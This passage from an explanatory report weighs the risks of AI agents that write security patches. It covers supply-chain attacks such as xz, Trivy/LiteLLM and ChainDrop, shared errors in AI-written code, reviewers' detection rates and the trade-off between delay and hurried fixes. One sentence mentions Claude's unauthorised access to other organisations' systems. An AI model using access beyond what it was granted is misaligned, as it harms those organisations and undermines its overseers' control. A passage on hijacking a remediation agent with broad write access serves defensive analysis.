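Checking signatures would have exposed the June commits, which had none, but the August commits had a valid signature from GitHub itself. Aguirre explains that the signature badge proves only that GitHub's system made the commit, not that anyone meant to make it. Many people may not think to check. Researchers who interviewed 17 open-source contributors found that awareness of impersonation was low and that few people sign their commits (Vanderbilt University, 2025).

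### Trusted maintainers and stolen credentials

The attacker who compromised xz, a compression library in most Linux systems, gained access by earning trust rather than by theft. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed good work for over two years and became a maintainer (Cox, *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, 2024). Jia Tan then hid a backdoor in the library that affected OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely, on Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora. Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, noticed slow logins and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024 (TechTarget, *XZ backdoor discovery reveals Linux supply chain attack*). By then it had reached development versions of major Linux systems, but few production ones (Wikipedia, *XZ Utils backdoor*).

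Attackers since then have mostly wanted credentials, often to reach the next victim. Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared on npm in September 2025, stole developers' tokens and used them to infect more packages. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP used a security tool in a similar way. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how the group hijacked aqua-bot, a service account belonging to Aqua Security. On 19 March the group published a malicious release of Aqua's vulnerability scanner, Trivy, and tampered with 75 of the 76 versions of the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines.

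LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use many different language models, was one of the projects running Trivy. Its maintainers believe that the compromised scanner ran in their build pipeline and read their release credentials. Five days after the Trivy attack, malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Requiring approval for packages gives little protection if an attacker holds a token that can approve them. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that attackers hit the project again in October, using stolen GitHub tokens both to push malicious packages and to approve them.

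In the axios attack on 31 March, the attacker used a fake company, a fake Slack workspace and a video meeting to persuade the lead maintainer to install malware. The attacker then published two small releases, one for each version series in use, and deleted users' warnings from the project's page. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's timeline.

These four attacks took very different times to come to light:

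| Attack | Bad code appeared | First noticed | What gave it away | Known or estimated reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Dependabot commits | 8 July 2023 | After 16 days | Unusual commits in a security firm's scans | Hundreds of projects |
| xz | February 2024 | After about a month | Slow logins | Development versions of major Linux systems |
| LiteLLM, first attack | 24 March 2026 | After 69 minutes | The malware crashed a researcher's computer | Over 2,500 organisations |
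| axios | 31 March 2026 | After about 40 minutes | Outside detections and users' warnings | At least 135 systems at one security firm's customers |

The reach figures for LiteLLM and axios aren't comparable. The LiteLLM figure is the security firm SOCRadar's estimate of possible exposure, while the axios figure counts only infections that one company, Huntress, confirmed. The bad axios versions stayed available for roughly three hours. Integrity360 reports about the same for LiteLLM, but SOCRadar says PyPI removed the bad LiteLLM versions within an hour. At its usual rate, axios would have had about 1.7 million downloads in three hours, but many would have been older versions.

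Quick detection doesn't always contain an attack. In the keyv case, attackers took over a maintainer's GitHub account and began publishing malicious releases on 4 August. Three minutes after the first one, their worm published a bad version of a package with a different owner. Aguirre thinks defenders were already responding a minute later. Even so, *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the worm, known as ChainDrop, poisoned 444 packages in under four hours. They included packages linked to Deliveroo and Qlik, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). The bad keyv release also had a valid provenance record, because the project's real pipeline had built it from code the attackers had already changed.

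Attacks have continued since. One linked to North Korea poisoned over 7,600 GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026).

These detection times are for malware, which tends to do something odd, such as slowing a login or crashing a computer. Lantern's thumbnail patch does nothing odd, so the times are a poor guide to how long a faulty fix would survive. It might last until somebody independently finds the full-picture flaw. The three-day wait wouldn't help much. GitHub concedes in *The case for a cooldown* that waiting does little against a backdoor that lies dormant, and a wrong patch is just as hard to notice.

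### One agent with access to many projects

ChainDrop had to steal new credentials to move from one owner's packages to another's. A company that sells a remediation agent could already hold permission to change thousands of customers' projects. An attacker who took over the company's systems might be able to change those projects without stealing any more credentials.

There appears to be no public case of attackers hijacking a remediation agent to change many customers' code, so this risk is an inference. The closest parallel is the attack on Trivy, which showed that one service account at a security company can affect other companies' build pipelines, and that security tools often run where they can read valuable credentials. But that account, aqua-bot, only published Aqua's own software, which customers then chose to run. An agent with write access could change customers' code without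 that choice, although separate short-lived credentials for each project would limit the damage.

### The same mistake in many places

Shared errors affect the worst case more than the average. Suppose 1,000 projects have copied the same flawed routine, and an agent's fix for it is wrong 10% of the time. On average, 100 projects will get a wrong patch, whether or not the errors are shared. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the number will rarely fall outside 80 to 120. If the agent makes the same choice everywhere, there is a 90% chance that no project gets a wrong patch and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do.

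Experiments put AI-written code somewhere between these extremes. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. For each pair of solutions, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number to expect by chance,

*F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T*

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the numbers of tests that each solution failed and *T* is the total number of tests. Two programs that each fail 10 tests out of 100 should share only one failure by chance. The real overlap was far larger, especially when both programs came from the same model.

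In a simulation, letting five programs vote on each answer raised the share of completely correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs' errors had been independent. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) are more optimistic in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which people independently wrote the same missile-launch program. On a million random inputs, two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The human-written programs also shared many failures, so the problem isn't unique to AI. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. This supports comparing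 patches from several different models, even though their errors overlap.

Security mistakes recur as well. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) tested three models on the same tasks and found that they produced the same classes of vulnerability, with only three vulnerabilities unique to one model. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each model also has its own typical weaknesses, which it repeats in unrelated kinds of programs. Someone who found a weak fix by one agent would therefore have some idea what to look for in its other work.

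Jo (2026) warns in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of excess agreement depends on what one counts as independent and on which models and tasks one compares. For example, most programs will fail a hard test, whoever wrote the program. These studies also cover newly written programs, not repairs. In the 1Password data, which does cover repairs, many patches from two models repeated the same Linux error. Shared mistakes are well established in experiments, but nobody seems to have shown the same wrong patch entering many live projects.

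### Security labels that speed a change through

GitHub's exemption for security updates is public policy, so a security label certainly makes some changes move faster. There seems to be no public case of a harmful change spreading further because of the exemption.

An honest mistake could easily do it, though. Suppose Lantern's advisory lists 2.4.1 as the fixed version. Dependabot opens pull requests in dependent projects without the three-day wait. When a project merges its update, the alert closes because the advisory lists the new version as fixed. The project's developers then have less reason to check Lantern than they had before the patch, although the full-picture view is still vulnerable.

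### One good fix for many users

A correct patch spreads the same way. If Lantern's maintainers move the length check to the routine that reads the length and publish 2.4.2, every program that got the faulty version can get the corrected one just as easily. Without shared libraries, each program would have its own image reader, with different flaws to fix.

The xz backdoor could reach OpenSSH only because some Linux systems had modified OpenSSH to use another library, which in turn loaded xz. Solar Designer (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that OpenSSH's developers wrote their own version of the one feature those systems needed. From release 9.8, every Linux system could have the feature without the extra library.

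Central control also makes it easier to correct a tool. GitHub gave Dependabot users the three-day wait by changing a default. It has also added OpenSSF's malware reports to its advisory database, so Dependabot can warn about more malicious packages. The maker of a remediation agent could suspend it for all customers within minutes, or search all its past patches for a mistake found in one of them. If each customer ran its own home-made agent, nobody could do this for all of them.

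Such a search could work but might miss something, as Anthropic's first search for Claude's unauthorised access to other organisations' systems did. Switching off an agent also doesn't remove the patches it has already written. Programs that include Lantern 2.4.1 stay vulnerable until someone rebuilds them with a corrected version, and many old projects have nobody to do that. From 8 December 2026, GitHub will turn off Dependabot alerts on most repositories with no activity for a year, according to a notice in its *How to choose the next safe step in application modernization*. If Lantern's maintainers correct their advisory after that date, most of those projects won't get an alert.

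## Whether human reviewers catch bad patches

Lantern's thumbnail patch would not have spread if the maintainer who reviewed it had thought of the full-picture view. The maintainer may have missed the problem because of reviewer over-trust, which means checking automated changes less closely than their real error rate warrants. A maintainer who over-trusts the agent sees that all the tests pass, reads the confident summary and merges the patch. The maintainer might instead have doubted the patch but had forty other pull requests waiting, or might have joined the project a month earlier and not known that the full-picture view copies captions.

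A maintainer may approve a bad patch because they trust the agent too much, have no time to review it properly, or don't know the code. The project's history looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Publishing the agent's error rate would help against over-trust but would do little about the other two causes.

### How often reviewers find a planted flaw

Researchers test whether reviewers catch flaws by hiding one in a code change and asking developers to review it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 people reviewed about 140 lines of code. For 80 of them, the code contained an SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets outsiders insert commands into a database query, and 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 reviewed code that failed to check a quantity supplied by the user, a flaw much like Lantern's missing length check. Only 14 of them (21%)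 found it.

The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, and let them look again. After this second look, 65 of 80 reviewers had found the SQL injection and 21 of 66 had found the unchecked quantity. About two-thirds of the second group missed the flaw even after being told there was one.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of asking reviewers at the start to look for security problems. Their 150 participants reviewed a code change that wrote sensitive information to a log and protected passwords with the outdated MD5 algorithm. All were told to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, as a plausible patch would. Of the 33 reviewers given no further instructions, one found the log flaw and seven found the MD5 flaw. Of the 41 asked to look for security problems, 19 found the log flaw and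 25 the MD5 flaw.

Reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the log flaw, but not significantly more likely to find the MD5 flaw. Many of those who missed the MD5 flaw said they lacked the knowledge or experience to recognise it. Others had been thinking about readability or code structure, and one assumed that somebody else would assess security separately.

A remediation agent's pull request is usually labeled as a vulnerability fix, so the results for reviewers who knew to look for security problems are probably more relevant. Even then, Lantern's reviewer would be focused on thumbnails. Maintainers should do better than these participants because they know their own code and have more at stake. Both experiments also used flaws planted in ordinary changes rather than in repairs.

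### Starting from a bad draft

Reviewers may also use an agent's patch as a starting point for their own fix. In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014) tested how this affects the result. They asked 95 people, including students and professional engineers, to fix five real bugs in Java software. For each bug, a participant got either the name of the faulty method or one of two machine-written patches. Both patches passed the tests, but developers and students in an earlier survey had rated one more acceptable than the other.

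| Help given | Correct fixes |
|---|---|
| Higher-rated patch | 82 of 116 (71%) |
| Name of the faulty method | 52 of 109 (48%) |
| Lower-rated patch | 37 of 112 (33%) |

A good patch clearly helped, most of all with the hardest bug, where the mistake was five lines above the crash. For that bug, 70% of the fixes submitted with the higher-rated patch were correct, compared with none without it. The harm from a bad patch is less certain, because the drop from 48% to 33% could be due to chance after allowing for differences between bugs and participants (p = 0.09). Neither kind of patch saved a significant amount of time. Tao and colleagues had warned participants that the patches might be wrong, so blind trust is unlikely to explain all the failures.

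Offering reviewers more candidate patches may not help either. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) showed two groups of developers the faulty line in C programs. One group also got five machine-written patches, one of them correct, but did not produce more correct fixes than the other group. This fits Mierczuk and colleagues' argument that judging a patch can take as much understanding as writing one. The repair tools in both experiments were much weaker than today's agents and didn't write fluent explanations, which might help or mislead a reviewer.

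### When reviewers know that an AI wrote the code

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants had to accept or reject a proposed revision, which could be right or wrong. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. Participants accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, so the experiment provides no clear evidence that people trust AI-written code too readily.

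A reviewer who gives an agent's patches the same scrutiny as a colleague's is still trusting the agent too much if its patches are wrong more often.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 65% said they start with less trust in an AI-written pull request than in a human one. If they still had doubts about a change, 44% said they would block approval if it was AI-written, compared with 19% if it was human-written. These answers are self-reported, and people may be less careful in practice. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

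No published experiment appears to have given reviewers a mix of correct and wrong AI-written security patches and counted how many of the wrong ones they accepted. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*. They showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities, each with two AI-written patches that passed the tests, and asked which patch was better. They then falsely claimed that a person had written one of the two and let participants choose again. Some switched to the supposedly human patch, but most ignored the claim.

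Participants always had to pick one of the patches, so the experiment can't show whether they would have rejected a bad one. They tended to prefer patches with a clear explanation of how they fixed the vulnerability. That could be a problem, because an agent can explain a wrong patch just as clearly, as one did with Lantern's thumbnail patch.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that will measure wrong fixes directly, although its participants will write patches, not review them. Sixty freelance developers will repair vulnerabilities with and without an AI assistant, and the researchers will then run hidden security tests on the results. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, two of the 16 unaided repairs kept the program working but left it insecure, and none of the 16 AI-assisted repairs did. The pilot is too small to establish a difference,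 but it shows that people also write superficial fixes without AI.

### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted to real projects. The pull requests dated from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, and the study identified 1,293 of them as security-related.

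| Pull requests | Share merged | Median time until closed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, security | 61.5% | 3.9 hours |
| Agents, other | 77.3% | 7 minutes |
| People, security | 79.2% | 7.0 hours |
| People, other | 83.5% | 4.4 hours |

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that maintainers are especially strict with agents' security work, because the gap in merge rates between security and other changes is 16 percentage points for agents but only 4 for people. But much of the difference comes from the size of the pull requests, which the researchers measured by the length of the description. Among agents' pull requests with short or medium descriptions, maintainers merged security changes about as often as other changes. Among those with long descriptions, they merged 53% of the security changes and 60% of the others.

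Three-quarters of the agents' security pull requests had long descriptions. If the same share of their other pull requests had long descriptions, these rates imply that maintainers would have merged about 66% of those. The gap in merge rates between security and other pull requests would then be under 5 points, close to the gap for human authors.

Merge rates don't measure how many bad patches reviewers catch. Maintainers also reject duplicate, badly timed or unwanted changes, and rejecting 38% of pull requests improves security only if the rejected ones are worse than the rest. Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 such pull requests and found that agents repeatedly introduced weaknesses, such as injection flaws, that reviewers need to catch. They also found that the quality of an agent's commit messages had little effect on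 whether maintainers accepted a change. This slightly eases the concern that good write-ups win reviewers over.

The figures for OpenAI's Codex are the most worrying: maintainers merged 87% of its security pull requests, and half of those that closed were closed within about four minutes. A reviewer can read a one-line fix in that time but can hardly look for a second path to the same flaw. However, developers start Codex themselves, so the person who merged the change may have studied it before the pull request opened. Codex's descriptions were also much shorter than those of Copilot or Claude Code, which suggests its tasks were easier.

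At one company, AI-written changes did not seem to cause extra repair work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) measured how often developers followed a merged change with a bug fix in the same project. Within a week, fixes were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-labelled changes than after other changes, but new features were also 4.8 points more common. The developers therefore seem to have been busier in general. Security flaws can easily go unnoticed for much longer than a week, so this measure would miss many of them.

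People also review an agent's actions while it works, by approving or refusing its requests for permission. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of these requests. The approval rate alone doesn't measure over-trust, because it also depends on how many requests are harmless. If 95% are harmless, for example, users are refusing some harmless ones. The share of harmful requests that users approve would be a more useful figure.

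### A second look at 435 Linux commits

In April 2021, the Linux kernel project banned the University of Minnesota from contributing because researchers there had sent it deliberately faulty patches as an experiment. Kernel developers then re-reviewed 435 of the university's earlier commits. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported that most were correct, but 39 needed fixing and later commits had already fixed another 25.

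About 15% of the commits were therefore wrong when experienced maintainers accepted them into Linux. Most of these seem to have been ordinary mistakes. In the second review, reviewers found 39 that nobody had yet corrected, probably because they now had a reason to be suspicious. Braz and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they asked people to look for security problems.

### Why the agent's error rate matters as much as the reviewer's skill

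Suppose an agent submits 100 patches that pass all the tests, but half of them are wrong. Reviewers who accept every correct patch and stop 70% of the wrong ones would merge 50 correct patches and 15 wrong ones, so 23% of merged patches would be wrong. If only 20 of the agent's patches were wrong, the same reviewers would merge 80 correct patches and 6 wrong ones, so 7% of merged patches would be wrong.

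In general, the share of merged patches that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) / (*e*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *e*)

where *e* is the share of submitted patches that are wrong and *c* is the share of wrong patches that reviewers stop. To get from 23% to 7% without a better agent, reviewers would have to stop 92.5% of the wrong patches instead of 70%. No group in the planted-flaw experiments came close to that.

| Submitted patches that are wrong | Reviewers stop 20% | Reviewers stop 70% | Reviewers stop 90% |
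|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 44% | 23% | 9% |
| A third | 29% | 13% | 5% |
| A fifth | 17% | 7% | 2% |

On PatchBench's deliberately hard tasks, about a third of the Codex patches that passed the basic checks were wrong. Reviewers first noticed the unchecked quantity roughly 20% of the time. If they caught wrong patches at that rate and merged the rest, 29% of the merged patches would be wrong.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of mistakes as agents improve. Better agents probably stop making obvious mistakes first, which leaves the subtle ones, and reviewers who rarely see a bad patch may stop looking for one. If an agent's error rate fell from 50% to 20% but reviewers went from stopping 70% of wrong patches to stopping 20%, they would merge 16 wrong patches out of every 100 submitted, up from 15. The share of merged patches that were wrong would still fall, from 23% to 17%, because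 reviewers would also merge many more correct ones.

### The load on maintainers

Agents also produce far more patches than people do. If the better agent sent 1,000 patches instead of 100, reviewers would have ten times as much to read, and even if they still caught 70% of the bad patches, they would merge the other 60.

Few projects can hire more reviewers. According to Zorz's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026), the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024. The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million.

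Careful review makes the shortage of time worse. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55% of respondents said that working through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, they also relied less on test coverage, and more of them would rewrite part of the code to check difficult logic. These checks are sensible, but a maintainer who does them for every patch will review fewer patches. Agents' security pull requests in AIDev also changed an average of 30 files, twice as many as their other pull requests, although a few very large changes may account for much of that.

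### Remedies and their measured effects

Asking reviewers to look for security problems is the easiest remedy and has the best evidence. Braz and colleagues also gave some reviewers a security checklist, and others a shorter one tailored to the code, with items that pointed to the planted flaws. Neither checklist led to significantly more detections than simply asking.

Agents can attach evidence to a patch, such as test results and an explanation. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools separate what the agent claims from what a person has confirmed. For Lantern, the tool would then show "all tests pass" separately from a note that nobody had checked the full-picture view. Nobody seems to have measured whether this helps reviewers catch wrong security patches. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), which covers a related task, suggests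 that developers may question an AI reviewer's advice more often when it comes with more explanation.

Smaller changes should help too, because reviewers accept more wrong revisions when code is complex. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* reports an experiment with 28 developers in which splitting a large change into coherent parts led reviewers to raise fewer false alarms. That saves time, but it doesn't mean reviewers catch more flaws. Security fixes also can't always be split safely. If one pull request repairs the thumbnail view and another the full-picture view, merging only one leaves Lantern vulnerable.

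A second reviewer catches some of what the first one misses. If two reviewers each had a 46% chance of finding a flaw, as with the log flaw in a security review, and their chances were independent, at least one would find it 71% of the time. For a flaw that each finds 21% of the time, the figure is 38%. Real pairs would probably do worse, since people tend to miss the same difficult flaws. Two reviewers would also need twice as much reviewing time, which many projects don't have.

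A team could measure its own detection rate by planting known bad patches in the review queue. The Minnesota ban is a good reason to get the maintainers' consent first. The team would also need to block these patches from any release. If reviewers stopped 21 of 30 planted patches, the best estimate of their detection rate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 85%. A more precise estimate would require many more planted patches, which the maintainers would have to review on top of the real ones.

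## Whether delay does more harm than a faulty patch

Lantern's maintainers could hold the thumbnail patch for a week so that a second person can review it and perhaps think to check the full-picture view. But every program that uses Lantern would stay open to the reported attack during that week, and the reporter may not be the only one who knows about it. Publishing at once would protect the thumbnail view a week sooner, but it would also reveal to everyone that Lantern handles captions unsafely.

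### What a mean of minus seven days says

Attackers often exploit vulnerabilities before a patch is available. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's yearly summary of the attacks it investigates, estimates that the mean time to exploit was −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks started an average of seven days before the supplier released a patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

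Czarniak takes the figure to mean that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists. That may be true, but a mean can't establish it. Suppose attackers first exploit one flaw 75 days before its patch and four others 10 days after theirs. The mean is (−75 + 4 × 10) / 5 = −7 days, yet anyone who installed patches within 10 days would have avoided four of the five attacks. Kutscher gives no median, so the actual distribution could be quite different from this example.

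The mean also leaves out every flaw that nobody has exploited, since such a flaw has no time-to-exploit value. Lantern's maintainers need to know how likely an attack is next week, and they can't work that out from the mean.

Quick patching can still help after the first attack. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before Microsoft fixed it in July 2025, and Help Net Security reports that three more did so afterwards. Customers who installed the patch at once were protected from the three later groups. They had no patch to install when the first groups attacked, and an agent that wrote patches faster would have helped only once Microsoft knew about the flaw.

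### Flaws that wait for a fix

Hospitals take an average of 491 days to fix a software flaw, according to ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research. Much of that time probably passes after a patch exists, because a hospital has to check that the update won't disrupt its equipment and then find a time to take the equipment out of use. An agent that wrote the patch in an hour instead of a week would hardly shorten the wait.

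For newly found flaws, the delay often comes earlier. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let companies use its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The security expert Bruce Schneier is unimpressed by the project's status report in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He accepts that the model is finding many flaws, some of them dangerous, but points out that "almost none of them has been patched". He also finds the data "fishy" and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details.

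A reader commented under the post that there were 23,019 findings and 75 patches, about one patch for every 300 findings, but gave no source. If the larger number counts raw findings, it will include duplicates and false alarms, so the true backlog would be smaller. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unfixed flaws private, but it could publish how many findings people have confirmed and how long each has waited. That would answer most of Schneier's doubts without helping attackers.

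Schneier wrote only two months after the project began, so many repairs may have been under way. Even in Patch the Planet, where engineers supply patches with their reports, fewer than a quarter of the issues have merged patches. However, the two projects chose different software and may count issues differently.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP's developers lost about two years partly because they feared a bad patch. In 2024, the language's first outside security audit in several years revealed a flaw in code that nearly every web request touches. Each possible repair could break existing programs, give attackers a new way to overload servers, or force changes to many extensions that other people maintained.

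The PHP Foundation explained that its security team decided by consensus and "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice" (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Nobody knew at the time how to take over a server with the flaw, and few developers understood that part of PHP well enough to fix it. Work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation now calls this "a structural failure" (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

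AI tools helped to end the delay. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported the flaw and a related one. OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. Poireault (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that the two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in and affected versions going back to PHP 5.4. About 70% of websites use PHP. The foundation made the repair its top priority and gave the fixes early to large web hosts and software distributors, on the understanding that they would keep them secret until the public release on 21 October.

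Information about the vulnerability leaked early when Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working and a forum user posted details on 20 October. The user later said they hadn't known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The foundation made its announcement a day early but was still packaging the fix, so for several hours attackers had clues while most users had no patch.

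Chainguard, one of the distributors, then released the fix to its customers before the agreed time. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this, but ericlbarnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes those reports. The foundation complained that attackers could study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it.

Security agencies advised organisations to patch immediately or go offline, according to Kelly's *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites down, and Greig puts the total in the hundreds. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how, even after the patches came out, administrators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how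 to tell that it had worked.

Attackers made many attempts, but most failed. Amazon recorded an attempt on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the release. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and later millions. But as of 26 October, there were no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Palo Alto Networks had claimed one but withdrawn the claim. A researcher at Perplexity set up decoy servers to be unusually easy to exploit and recorded 35 successful attacks on them.

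The first serious break-ins came to light soon afterwards. In *PHP2Shell*, Tsai (2026) quotes the security firm Dream, whose researchers found traces of an AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some in a network linked to the US government. In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) gives the number as 24 firewalls and links the attackers to China.

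Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle this, since it may be partly a result of so many people patching or going offline. The attack was also difficult. According to an explanation Tsai cites, it relies on a server handling requests in a predictable order, which busy websites seldom do. Trail of Bits' chief executive says the firm has an unpublished exploit that works on ordinary servers under load, so the next attackers may find it easier.

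Many servers will stay vulnerable for a long time. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 use versions too old to receive the fix. Cisco's researchers estimate that about half of all vulnerable systems may never get a patch.

PHP is a good example of the harm that delay can do, but a remediation agent would not have removed the cause of the delay. The developers could not decide which programs to break, and writing a patch faster would not have settled that. An agent could have helped by drafting all the possible repairs and testing each one against the popular extensions, so that the team could discuss test results instead of fears. The developers' caution was reasonable, since a faulty change to code that runs on 70% of websites could have caused a huge outage.

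### How a fix gives the flaw away

When an open-source project publishes a fix, anyone can read the changed lines. For other software, attackers can compare the old program with the new one. Lantern's thumbnail patch adds a check on the length of a caption. Anyone who reads it learns that Lantern used to trust that length and will wonder where else it does. Before the patch, only the reporter and the maintainers may have known about the caption problem. Now many more people can find the full-picture flaw, while users who installed the update believe they are safe.

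The jump in attacks on PHP fits this account, although the publicity and the exploits that researchers published must have contributed.

Incomplete fixes were a problem long before agents wrote any. Among Trail of Bits' clients, 12.5% of first fixes didn't fully resolve the flaw. Oren Yomtov of the security firm Terra Security searched every published CVE record and every GitHub-reviewed advisory for fixes that a later advisory described as incomplete or easy to bypass. Markovic (2026) reports in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* that the share of open-source fixes on GitHub with such a follow-up was low and steady for years, then rose about eightfold in 2026.

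The eightfold rise is hard to interpret without the starting point. If the share rose from 0.1%, for example, more than 99% of fixes would still have no reported fault. More people may also be checking fixes, with better AI tools, and some of the fixes in 2026 came from agents, so the rise doesn't show that developers are writing worse fixes.

Yomtov also found that fixes for flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities later turned out to be broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same suppliers, and suspects that this is because more people study those patches. If so, an incomplete fix is most likely to be discovered when attackers are already interested, which is also when developers have the best reason to hurry.

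Roundcube, a webmail program, needed four attempts to stop outsiders from using it to reach private network addresses. The first fix, in March 2026, blocked only some of the ways to write such an address. Closing the remaining gaps took three more fixes, each with its own CVE entry, in May, July and August. Microsoft had a worse outcome with a Windows flaw. Attackers could get around its February patch until Microsoft fixed the bypass in April, and this second flaw also ended up on the government's list.

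### An update that crashed 8.5 million computers

A hurried change can also break the system it was meant to protect. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an automatic update to its software on Windows computers. A mismatch in the update's new data for recognising attacks made the software read outside the proper area of memory. Windows crashed, and on many machines it crashed again at every restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures.

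CrowdStrike had an automatic check for such updates, but the check had a bug and passed the faulty file. The company then sent the file to customers without trying it on a small group first. No AI agent was involved, and the update didn't fix a vulnerability, so the case is weak evidence of how often hurried patches cause outages. But it shows how much damage a faulty update can do when nobody has to approve its installation.

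### Comparing a week's delay with a hurried patch

A maintainer can compare the two costs with a rough calculation. Suppose that reviewing a patch takes *d* extra days and would catch every fault in it, an assumption that favours waiting. Hurrying does less expected harm if

*p* × *d* × (1 − *w*) × *A* > *w* × *r* × *A* + *b* × *B*

Here *p* is the daily chance of a successful attack, *w* is the chance that the hurried patch leaves the flaw open, and *b* is the chance that the patch breaks the service. If the flaw stays open, *r* is how much the patch raises the chance of an attack by revealing it. *A* is the harm from an attack, and *B* is the harm from a broken service. The left side is the harm that hurrying avoids, and the right side is the harm it risks.

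The numbers below are invented for illustration. In every row, review takes 7 days, *w* is 20%, *r* and *b* are 5%, and an attack does 100 units of harm.

| Situation | Daily chance of attack | Harm if the service breaks | Harm avoided by hurrying | Harm risked by hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website, actively exploited flaw | 2% | 10 | 11.2 | 1.5 |
| Website, quiet flaw | 0.01% | 10 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
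| Hospital ventilator, actively exploited flaw | 2% | 400 | 11.2 | 21 |

With these numbers, the website's owner should hurry if attackers are exploiting the flaw and wait if they aren't. Hurrying becomes the better choice when the daily chance of attack exceeds about 0.27%. For the actively exploited flaw, it stays better unless more than about 71% of hurried patches leave the flaw open. On PatchBench, the share of wrong patches among those that pass the basic checks is well below that.

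For the ventilator, waiting looks better because a breakdown could kill someone and the table assumes that an attack would do only a quarter as much harm. If an attacker could also stop the machine, so that an attack did 400 units of harm, hurrying would avoid 44.8 units and risk 24. Waiting is therefore not always the better choice for a dangerous system. The hospital has to ask whether an attacker could cause the same failure as a bad patch, and whether the machine needs to be on a network.

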